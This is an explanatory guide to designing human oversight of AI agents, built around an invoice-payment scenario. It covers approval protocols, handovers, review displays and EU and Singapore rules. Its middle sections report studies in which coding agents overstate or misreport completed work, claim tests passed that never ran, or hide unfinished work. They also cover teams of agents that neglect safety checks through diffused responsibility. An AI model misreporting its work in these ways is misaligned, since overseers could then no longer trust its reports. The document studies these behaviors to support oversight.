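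Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools have not held a connection open while they wait for input. If the note a tool uses to resume its work affects what the tool may do, the protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* specification requires the tool to protect the note against tampering. It recommends that the note include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. These measures don't stop someone from submitting a valid approval twice, so a tool that sends money must keep its own list of used approvals. Körbächer adds that the protocol lets a tool ask for more input forever, and recommends limiting the number of rounds.

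Because LangGraph restarts a paused step from the beginning, a step that emails the supplier and then pauses to ask about the payment will send the email again when it resumes. To prevent this, the designer should place the question before any action with an outside effect, or put the email in a separate step.

Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes how recent versions refuse a second answer to a request that already has one. With durable mode on, feedback applies only to the output that the reviewer read, so if the task fails and a retry produces something different, Airflow asks again. But reviewers can also approve from a general list of required actions that doesn't display the agent's output, so a reviewer in a hurry can approve work without opening it. The invoice software should offer the approval button only where the amount and both account numbers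 are visible.

None of these tools includes a record of who in a company may change a supplier's bank details. MCP requires the tool to tie a request to a user's identity, but the company still has to supply a list of what each user may approve.

### When nobody answers

Tools also differ in what they do when a reviewer doesn't reply. LangGraph waits indefinitely unless the developer adds a limit. Airflow can set a time limit for the whole review, after which the task fails. For each request, the designer has to choose among four ways of handling a missing reply.

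| Response to silence | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Delay does little harm and other work can continue | Nobody notices that the task has stopped |
| Take a safe default | One outcome is easy to reverse or leaves things as they are | The default turns out to have a cost, such as a late fee |
| Escalate | The decision can't wait, and someone else has the authority | The deputy lacks the background, or each person assumes the other will answer |
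| Cancel | The request no longer makes sense after the deadline | The agent leaves half-finished work behind |

The responses work better in combination. For Harlow's payment, the software could remind Tom at 2:30 p.m., send the request to his deputy at 3:30 and hold the payment at 5. If the payment is still on hold when the invoice falls due, the finance manager can decide whether to accept a late fee. Silence should never count as consent to an irreversible action, because the software can't distinguish a reviewer who has no objection from one who is away.

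Approvals need a time limit as well. If Tom confirms the account today but a dispute delays the payment for three weeks, his phone call is weak evidence by then. The software could let the approval expire after a day or two, then ask him again and show his earlier answer.

### Handing the work to someone else

When the deputy takes over, or the clerk's shift ends, the next person needs more than the current status. Hospitals face the same problem each time one doctor hands patients to another. Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a remedy in a large study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. Nine pediatric training programs in the United States and Canada taught their resident doctors to hand over patients in a fixed format called I-PASS, whose letters stand for the five parts in the table.

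| Part | In the hospital | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | One urgent item: Harlow, $20,000, by 4:30 p.m. |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is here and what has happened | New account on invoice 212; nobody has reached Harlow |
| Action list | What to do, and who does it | Tom's deputy calls the number on file |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do then | If Harlow denies the change, hold the payment and alert the finance manager |
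| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the plan and asks questions | The deputy writes what they will do next |

The researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, while unpreventable harm barely changed. Handovers still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

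The study had no control group, so other improvements in the hospitals may have contributed, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. The programs also included training, observation with feedback, and a campaign to keep the habit going, so the five headings alone might achieve much less. All the handovers were between people. An agent can easily fill in the first four headings, though it may get them wrong, but only the receiver can complete the fifth. Asking the deputy to write one sentence about what they will do next checks whether they have understood the note. This is worth the effort for an open $20,000 question, but not for every handover.

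People also hand work back to the agent. When a user takes over the browser in Magentic-UI, the interface reminds them to tell the agent what they changed. People will forget, so the agent should reread the page or the records before it continues.

### Who raises a problem when several agents share the work

Suppose the company replaces its invoice agent with a team in which one agent matches invoices, another books costs, a third schedules payments and a fourth writes emails. The matching agent sees the new bank details, but payments aren't its job. The payment agent receives an invoice marked "matched" and has no reason to look further. Each agent does its own work correctly, but none of them asks the clerk about the new bank details.

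*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated failures like this. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same programming job to one agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model.

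One job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

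A more capable model doesn't reliably fix this. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis job but the smallest (3 points) on a second job, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. A company can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

Much of the gap on the sepsis job came from *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 points more of the cases than teams did. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviors, the difference shrank to about 4 points. The behaviors explained much less of the gap on the news recommender.

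Many obvious remedies did not work reliably, including group chats, agents' reviews of one another's work, reviews focused on safety, telling every agent that it was responsible for safety, and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and named one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the work. With all five models, this brought teams on the sepsis job back to the level of single agents. On the recommender, it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. A similar arrangement with an ethics lead also helped teams that wrote consulting proposals.

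All the models came from Anthropic, and another model labeled the agents' behavior. The researchers also used the single agent as the standard for good behavior, which is debatable when two goals conflict. A person should decide how many missed cases a hospital should accept to save money, because that is a question of values, and a single agent that settles it alone also takes that decision away from them.

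For the invoice team, the designer could write down the conditions every payment must meet and make one agent responsible for checking them across the whole run. That agent needs a tool that can hold any payment, whichever agent scheduled it, and a direct route to the people who can decide. Its requests should go to one named person with a named deputy, because if they go to a mailbox that five clerks share, each clerk may assume another has called Harlow.

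## Reporting finished work so that errors can be found

Finding a mistake in the 5 p.m. payments still helps after they go out. The clerk can correct a wrong account code before the company closes its books, or ask a supplier to return an overpayment. The clerk usually starts the search with the completion report, in which the agent describes its own work.

### What completion reports contain

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of what the agents did. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with programming agents, mostly Claude Code. From each session they took the agent's stated plan, the action log and the final message to the developer, where these existed. Prose can't be compared directly with tool calls, so they sorted every planned step, logged action and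 reported claim into six types, such as running a command, reading and writing.

On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven logged actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone, its average F1 score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

Both figures depend heavily on length. The typical session had 59 actions, the typical report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Such a report could cover no more than 7% of the actions, even if one claim was "I updated all 30 files". The reconstruction has a similar limit, since a model that listed four actions correctly and nothing else would score only 0.13. So the study shows that reports are short, but it is weaker evidence about whether they are good summaries. Reports also left out only slightly more (1.6 percentage points) in sessions where the developer later changed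 or removed the agent's code, so a brief report isn't much of a warning sign.

The researchers also tested whether reports lean towards the plan when the work departs from it. They used two measures:

divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) ÷ |*P*|

lean towards the plan = [LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)] ÷ |*R*|

*P*, *L* and *R* are the sequences of action types in the plan, the log and the report, and |*P*| and |*R*| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. LCS is the number of steps in the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so the divergence is one third. If the agent then reports that it changed the file and ran the tests, both steps match the plan but only one matches the log, so the lean is (2 − 1)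 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log of its work (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this pattern follows from the formulas, because if an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan and the report can't match the plan better than the log. Still, reports matched the plan better than the log in 39% of the sessions that had a plan, a log and a report. A clerk who approved the plan would have trouble noticing, because the report describes what they expected.

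One of the study's measures failed validation. The researchers used a language model to check whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't place. When they judged 99 of these claims by hand, they found that 36% were supported, while the model had labeled 67% as supported. Agreement was a little better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were unsupported.

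*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate from the same collection, because people labeled the claims. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 57 contained three or more such claims.

They also classified 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The table shows the three kinds of overstatement, with an invented example of each from the invoice run.

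| What went wrong | Share of claims | Programming example | Invoice equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the work is missing | 32% | "All changes are in place", but some controls on the page still used the old text boxes | "All costs booked", but the agent never opened a second folder of invoices |
| The work fails under some condition | 21% | A database repair skipped tables that already had a certain kind of key | "No duplicates", but the check misses an invoice that arrives under two numbers |
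| A partial check stands in for the result | 17% | A plugin passed a test with a stand-in for the real program, then froze in the real one | "Suppliers paid", because the payment file had the right format |

The agents had usually done real work in these cases. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". These examples include only overstatements that a user noticed, so subtler kinds may be missing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) documents that agents also sometimes hide that they haven't finished.

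An agent's admission that its work is unfinished seems more reliable than its claim that the work is complete. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents. Agents admitted failure or partial completion in 21 final reports, and the records contradicted none of them. In all nine reports with unsupported claims, the agents said that the work was complete. In one of these, the agent wrote that all its citations worked, one round after a judge had told it that none of them matched. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers should spend more time on items marked "done".

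### Which omissions matter

If the invoice agent makes ten tool calls per invoice, its log has 4,000 entries. A report that included one in eleven would list more than 360 actions, which is more than anyone would want to read. A good report would probably include far fewer, so leaving actions out isn't a fault in itself.

An omission matters if the missing fact would change what the reader does next. The clerk needs to know that the agent guessed an account code, because they might correct it, and that it never looked for duplicate invoices, because they might look for them. The report can leave out the fact that the agent opened invoice 87 twice.

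An agent can also report a result that its log doesn't support. About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich collected were about outcomes, such as "All tests pass". In the session where an agent made that claim, the log contained only searches through the test files, and the agent never ran the tests. A log can show that an agent took an action, such as sending an email, but it supports a claim about an outcome only if it contains a check of that outcome.

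Even a check that an agent really ran may not establish much. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work by typing commands. The agents tried to check their finished work more than 99% of the time, but nearly four in ten wrong results passed. When a check exposed a real error, the agents fixed it only about half the time. "I checked the totals" is therefore weak evidence unless the agent also reports what it compared them with.

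### How people review finished work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise programming agents. Most rarely watched an agent work and relied on reviewing the result, for which they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
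- They skimmed the output and made spot checks.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the code "looked legit".

These shortcuts save a lot of time, and some are reasonable for a prototype. But a plan doesn't show which steps the agent later abandoned, and tests catch only the mistakes they cover. Spot checks are more likely to catch common mistakes than rare ones. If 20 of the 400 invoices have the wrong account code, a clerk who checks ten at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If only one invoice is wrong, the chance is 2.5%.

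The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and most of the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews show which shortcuts people use, but not how often they use them or how many errors they miss. A clerk reviewing 400 invoices has more to skim than these developers did and may have no automatic tests to rely on.

### What a better display changes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier.

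In the first study, people used the ordinary trace. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer, six of them because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. The trace included far more detail than anyone wanted, but it didn't make this important guess easy to see.

The second study compared three shorter displays the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written explanation with links to screenshots. The third, called a *specification*, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to decide whether each answer was correct.

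| Display | Correct judgments on wrong answers | Correct judgments overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Each display had its own three questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference. But participants' explanations help show why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable process can still include a search for the wrong date, and a flowchart makes the order of the steps easier to see than the date.

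For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong. The last column gives *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large.

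| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people recognized a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Correct judgments overall | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The new display made people faster at finding errors, but it doesn't seem to have helped them find more. Judging from the published averages, participants recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because people using the ordinary trace rejected two correct answers. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display.

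These results are uncertain because so few people took part. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. But the check marks could plausibly explain the misplaced confidence. They were based on the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark.

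*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people judged an agent's finished work more accurately when they could see the run as a diagram. The paper's tool, Trace2Flow, draws the diagram and lets users open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed tasks, such as screening job applicants. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram, and in 7 of 23 with only the chat window. They were right mainly when they compared several sources, such as the prompt, the output and the settings of a step.

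Every task in that study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The graph may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good work from bad. The result also doesn't directly contradict Microsoft's experience with flowcharts, because Trace2Flow showed each step's inputs and outputs, where many of the mistakes were.

### Defects that pass the available checks

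In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested whether people find mistakes that nothing points out. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a *silent defect*, a mistake that the checks didn't catch. The programmers were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

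Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high in these 43 cases as when they fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

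Most people did check. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks, but the search for the defect could still fail at several stages:

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some additional checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

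Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They missed the most defects by relying on general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a canceled charge was sensible but wouldn't reveal this error, whereas testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

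A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only on the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second figure comes from only six people and some defects were much harder to find than others. If the effect is real, a clerk who finds one wrong booking may check the next invoice closely and later ones less carefully.

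Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. Afterwards they were better at recognizing a defect when the evidence showed one, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and short Python exercises are only a rough guide to other work.

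### Linking each claim to its evidence

A report can make checking faster by linking each claim to the record that supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes how to build such links for a programming agent. The software first copies the messages, tool calls and results from the session. A second agent then groups these records into steps and connects them with labels such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer can trace a claim to the file or table behind it, then see which action produced that evidence and whether anything checked it.

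The copied records are more reliable than the links, because the second agent decides what supports what. Kim and colleagues keep the records and links separate so that a reviewer can distinguish what the software recorded from what a model inferred. They demonstrated the system on two example sessions.

*HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that opens the web pages behind a web agent's answers and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people checked the agent's answers to everyday questions. On questions they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 with an ordinary chat display that included source links. They submitted the right answer 82% of the time with the tool and 75% with the chat display, but the study was too small to show that this difference was real. Their confidence was also higher with the tool, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.8. Some participants checked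 that the agent had taken the expected steps, but not whether it had taken them correctly.

In another study, *PageGuide* (2026), highlighting the evidence on a web page raised accuracy from 53% to 62% on tasks where people had to find information on long, crowded pages. Links probably help most when the evidence is hard to find, and less when it is in plain view but the reviewer doesn't realize that it is wrong or incomplete.

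Missing evidence can also be informative. In one case from *HANSEL*, an agent answered a question about a wheelchair-accessible bar from its general knowledge rather than from a page it had visited. Showing that the answer had no evidence pages would have made the problem obvious.

Software can also check a report before a person reads it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log. On 2,356 claims, it flagged 87% of those that human annotators had judged false or unsupported, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. The invoice software could use such a detector to return doubtful claims to the agent for correction. It shouldn't label the remaining claims "verified", since the detector misses about one bad claim in eight.

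### A completion report for the invoice run

A useful completion report covers the result for each requirement, the choices the agent made for the user, what it didn't do or check, and any effects that nobody can undo. It also links to the log. For the invoice run, the clerk might receive this:

> **Invoice run: 180 of 181 payments sent, one on hold** (5:20 p.m.)
>
> **Still open**
>
> - Harlow Packaging, $20,000: not paid, because nobody has confirmed the new bank details. Tom in purchasing has the request. The invoice is due in nine days. [Open]
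> - Four payment notices came back undelivered. [Addresses]
>
> **What you asked for**
>
> - Match each invoice to a purchase order: 400 of 400 matched. In 12 cases the price differed, but within the finance manager's tolerance. [List]
> - Book the costs to Q3, which you said means October–December: 400 of 400 booked. [Entries]
> - Pay what is due: the bank accepted 180 of 181 payments. It hasn't yet confirmed that the money arrived. The other 219 invoices aren't due. [Bank's reply]
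> - Email the suppliers: 180 notices sent, four returned. [Mail log]
>
> **Choices I made for you**
>
> - Booked six freight charges to account 5210, as last month. [Change]
> - Applied a $340 credit from Marlow Print to the older of two open orders. [Change]
>
> **Not done or not checked**
>
> - I didn't compare the invoices with delivery records, so you may have paid for goods that never arrived.
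> - I looked for duplicate invoices only among this year's payments.
>
> **Can't be undone**
>
> - 180 payments, $214,300 in total. The finance manager approved the one above the limit. [Payments] [Approval]
> - 176 emails delivered.
>
> [Full action log]

The headline includes the payment on hold because a busy clerk might read nothing else. "Invoice run complete" would be the kind of overstatement that Yang and colleagues found most often.

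The software should save the clerk's requirements at the start, record any later changes, and insert both into the report. If the agent restates the task at the end, it may leave out a part it forgot to do. As in the status view, the figures should come from software records wherever possible. This also keeps the report from presenting planned work as finished work.

The software should report only what the evidence for each result supports. "The bank accepted 180 payments" is a smaller claim than "180 suppliers paid", and the difference would matter to a supplier whose money hadn't arrived. The software should show a number such as "180 of 181" instead of a green check mark, because the number is just as quick to read and harder to misunderstand. If it can't find a record that supports a result, it should write "unknown" instead of using the agent's estimate.

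The list should include only choices that the agent could reasonably have made differently, starting with those that involve the most money. In the aquarium task, participants would have known exactly what to check if the list had included "I couldn't find the child's price, so I estimated it."

The section on what the agent didn't check is the hardest to write, since an agent may not detect that it has skipped something. The designer can list the checks that an invoice run normally needs, such as looking for duplicates and comparing deliveries. The software can then search the log for each one and report any it can't find. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest that an interface could mark outcome claims when the log contains no action that verified them.

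The report could also help the clerk choose an example that would reveal a mistake, such as the Marlow Print credit. If the supplier charged $340 and credited the same amount, the balance on that order should be zero, and any other figure would mean the agent handles credits incorrectly. One such example for each rule would probably be more useful than ten invoices chosen at random, although nobody seems to have tested this.

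No study has tested the whole format either. The evidence for its parts comes from small experiments, mostly with programmers or people checking answers from the web. They suggest that the format would save the clerk time, but it might not help the clerk find more errors. A neat report could make the clerk too confident. A cognitive forcing step might reduce this risk. For example, the clerk could work out the balance on one order before the report shows it.

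If the clerk asks the agent to correct one account code, the report needs only the old and new codes and a link to the entry. After a larger correction, the software should list everything that has changed since the last report. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed complained that they had to review all the code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something else.

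## Meeting legal requirements for human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as *high-risk*. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts making important decisions about people without real human involvement. The invoice agent mostly falls outside these rules, but a small change in what it does could bring it under them.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

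An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an outside body has to assess. It is also high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The listed uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as public benefits and credit), law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The list is closed, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it could lose a company a lot of money.

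Paying suppliers isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude even a system that rates the creditworthiness of companies, provided it isn't meant to evaluate anyone's personal finances. The Act's oversight duties therefore don't apply to the $20,000 payment to Harlow Packaging, though the company making the payment still has other reasons to check it.

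According to the European Commission, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list of high-risk uses, so a company can't make a hiring agent low-risk by having a manager approve each rejection. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate such things as their reliability or performance at work.

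An agent's output can determine whether one of these exemptions applies. In the Commission's examples, a system that files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could be exempt, but probably wouldn't be if it labeled documents "useful" or "less useful". A system that shows an official the relevant legal provisions may be doing only preparatory work, but one that recommends an outcome is not. A designer who adds a "suggested answer" to save the reviewer time could therefore make an exempt system high-risk. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid this, because the Commission assesses connected agents as a single system if they together serve a listed purpose.

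If the company asked its invoice agent to rank freelance designers for the next contract, based on their past work and prices, that use would probably be high-risk, because the employment area covers selecting people for work, including self-employed people. An AI system that scores the clerks on how carefully they review payments could also be high-risk.

A company may take on the maker's legal duties as well as its own if the maker sold the agent only for bookkeeping and the company changes its purpose in a way that makes it a high-risk system. If the maker advertises the agent for any kind of office work, the agent may count as high-risk from the start. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough when the marketing promotes them.

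### What Article 14 asks of the output

Under the AI Act, the *provider* is the organization that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organization that uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. How much oversight is needed depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

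The article lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't require a person to approve every action. It also doesn't prescribe any screens, so the last two columns of the table below are one interpretation. They treat the invoice agent as if it were high-risk.

| What people must be able to do | Output that would support it | In the invoice run |
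|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do | Known weaknesses, shown beside the work they affect | "I didn't compare the invoices with delivery records" |
| Notice anomalies and malfunctions | A status view that puts unusual items first | A supplier's account differs from the one on file |
| Stay aware that they may rely on the system too much | Evidence before any recommendation | The clerk works out one balance before seeing the agent's figure |
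| Interpret the output correctly | A statement of exactly what each result means | "The bank accepted 180 payments", not "180 suppliers paid" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Controls for single items, as easy to use as approval | Hold one payment and send the rest |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button, then a list of what has and hasn't happened | The run stops between payments and lists those already sent |

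A provider could meet some of these requirements without improving oversight much. The third row covers *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. On this point, the article requires only that people can remain aware of the tendency. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" might satisfy that, but it probably wouldn't make the oversight effective, which the article also requires.

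An agent is harder to override or stop than a system that only gives advice. The reviewer has to be able to override a payment while it is still a draft. Stopping the agent is safe only if the work is left in a known state. If the invoice agent stops halfway through sending a payment file, a clerk who restarts it might pay some suppliers twice.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer can't act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses.

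Sterz and colleagues, who analyzed the article shortly before the Act became law, found the list uneven. The requirement for a stop button is concrete, but the requirement to "properly understand" the system's limitations is vague. The list names automation bias but omits other biases, exhaustion and lack of motivation. It also requires people to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. In the Harlow case, the input matters most, because only one email supports the new account number.

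### The deployer's duties and the dates

The company that uses a high-risk system has duties of its own under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also:

- follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities
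- report serious incidents, starting with the provider
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work
- tell people when a system with a use listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them

Some of these duties affect how an agent is designed. Its action log has to be stored where the company can keep it for six months, and someone needs a way to suspend every run at once, not just the one on their screen.

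The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The reasons given for the change include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will assess systems.

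A high-risk system that is on the market before its compliance date must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Makers of agents often replace the underlying model and add tools, so a commercial agent might not stay exempt for long.

Providers and deployers of any AI system, including ordinary agents, must already take measures to support *AI literacy* among the staff who use it. Under the amendment, they no longer have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. If the invoice company is in the EU, it could show its clerks some of the mistakes the agent has made and how to recognize them.

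Designers still have little official advice on Article 14. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline on human oversight.

### When a person's involvement counts under the GDPR

The GDPR applies whether or not the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan application is the usual example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still request human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

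A company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from Europe's data protection regulators, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's result without any real influence on it. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

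In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman who applied for a loan, and the lender refused her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a person at the end of a process therefore doesn't necessarily make the decision a human one.

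The UK has since adopted a similar test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The European Commission proposed rewording the EU's Article 22 in November 2025, so a company should check which text is in force.

Most of the invoice company's suppliers are companies, which Article 22 doesn't protect, but it does protect individuals such as a freelance designer. If the agent flags her invoice as possibly fraudulent and doesn't pay it, she may be unable to pay her rent, which could well count as a significant effect. The decision should then go to someone who can release the money. They need her invoice, the contract and any explanation she has given, as well as the agent's fraud flag. The request can be short, as long as it links to all of this and the reviewer has time to read it. If the log shows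 that the reviewer agreed with the agent 200 times in a row, after three seconds each time, the company would have trouble arguing that the reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

### Singapore's framework for agents

The AI Act and the GDPR were not written with agents in mind. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance specifically on agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It asks organizations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly.

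To keep people accountable, the framework recommends defining checkpoints where the agent needs human approval. The agent should ask, for example, before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment. Unusual behavior, such as opening a database outside the scope of the agent's job, can also trigger a checkpoint, and users can add their own limits. The framework also recommends making approval requests easy to understand, training the people who answer them and auditing whether the oversight works.

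These checkpoints are similar to those in the invoice workflow, except that payments are irreversible and the company lets most of them follow fixed rules. If the clerk had to approve 180 payments individually, they would probably click through them quickly. The company could follow the recommendation by having the clerk approve the day's payments as one batch, with the doubtful ones already removed.

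### What an interface cannot supply

A well-designed request can give a reviewer nearly all the information about a payment and still fail because of how the company organizes the work. Sterz and colleagues list factors that help or hinder each of their four conditions for effective oversight, and many of these factors are outside the software.

Authority and time both affect whether a person can change the outcome. If Tom in purchasing can confirm Harlow's new account but only the finance manager is allowed to delay a payment, Tom can discover the fraud but be unable to stop it. Time pressure can make a person miss information or, in extreme cases, leave them unable to act. A request that reaches Tom at 4:55 p.m. technically meets its deadline but leaves him no time to call Harlow.

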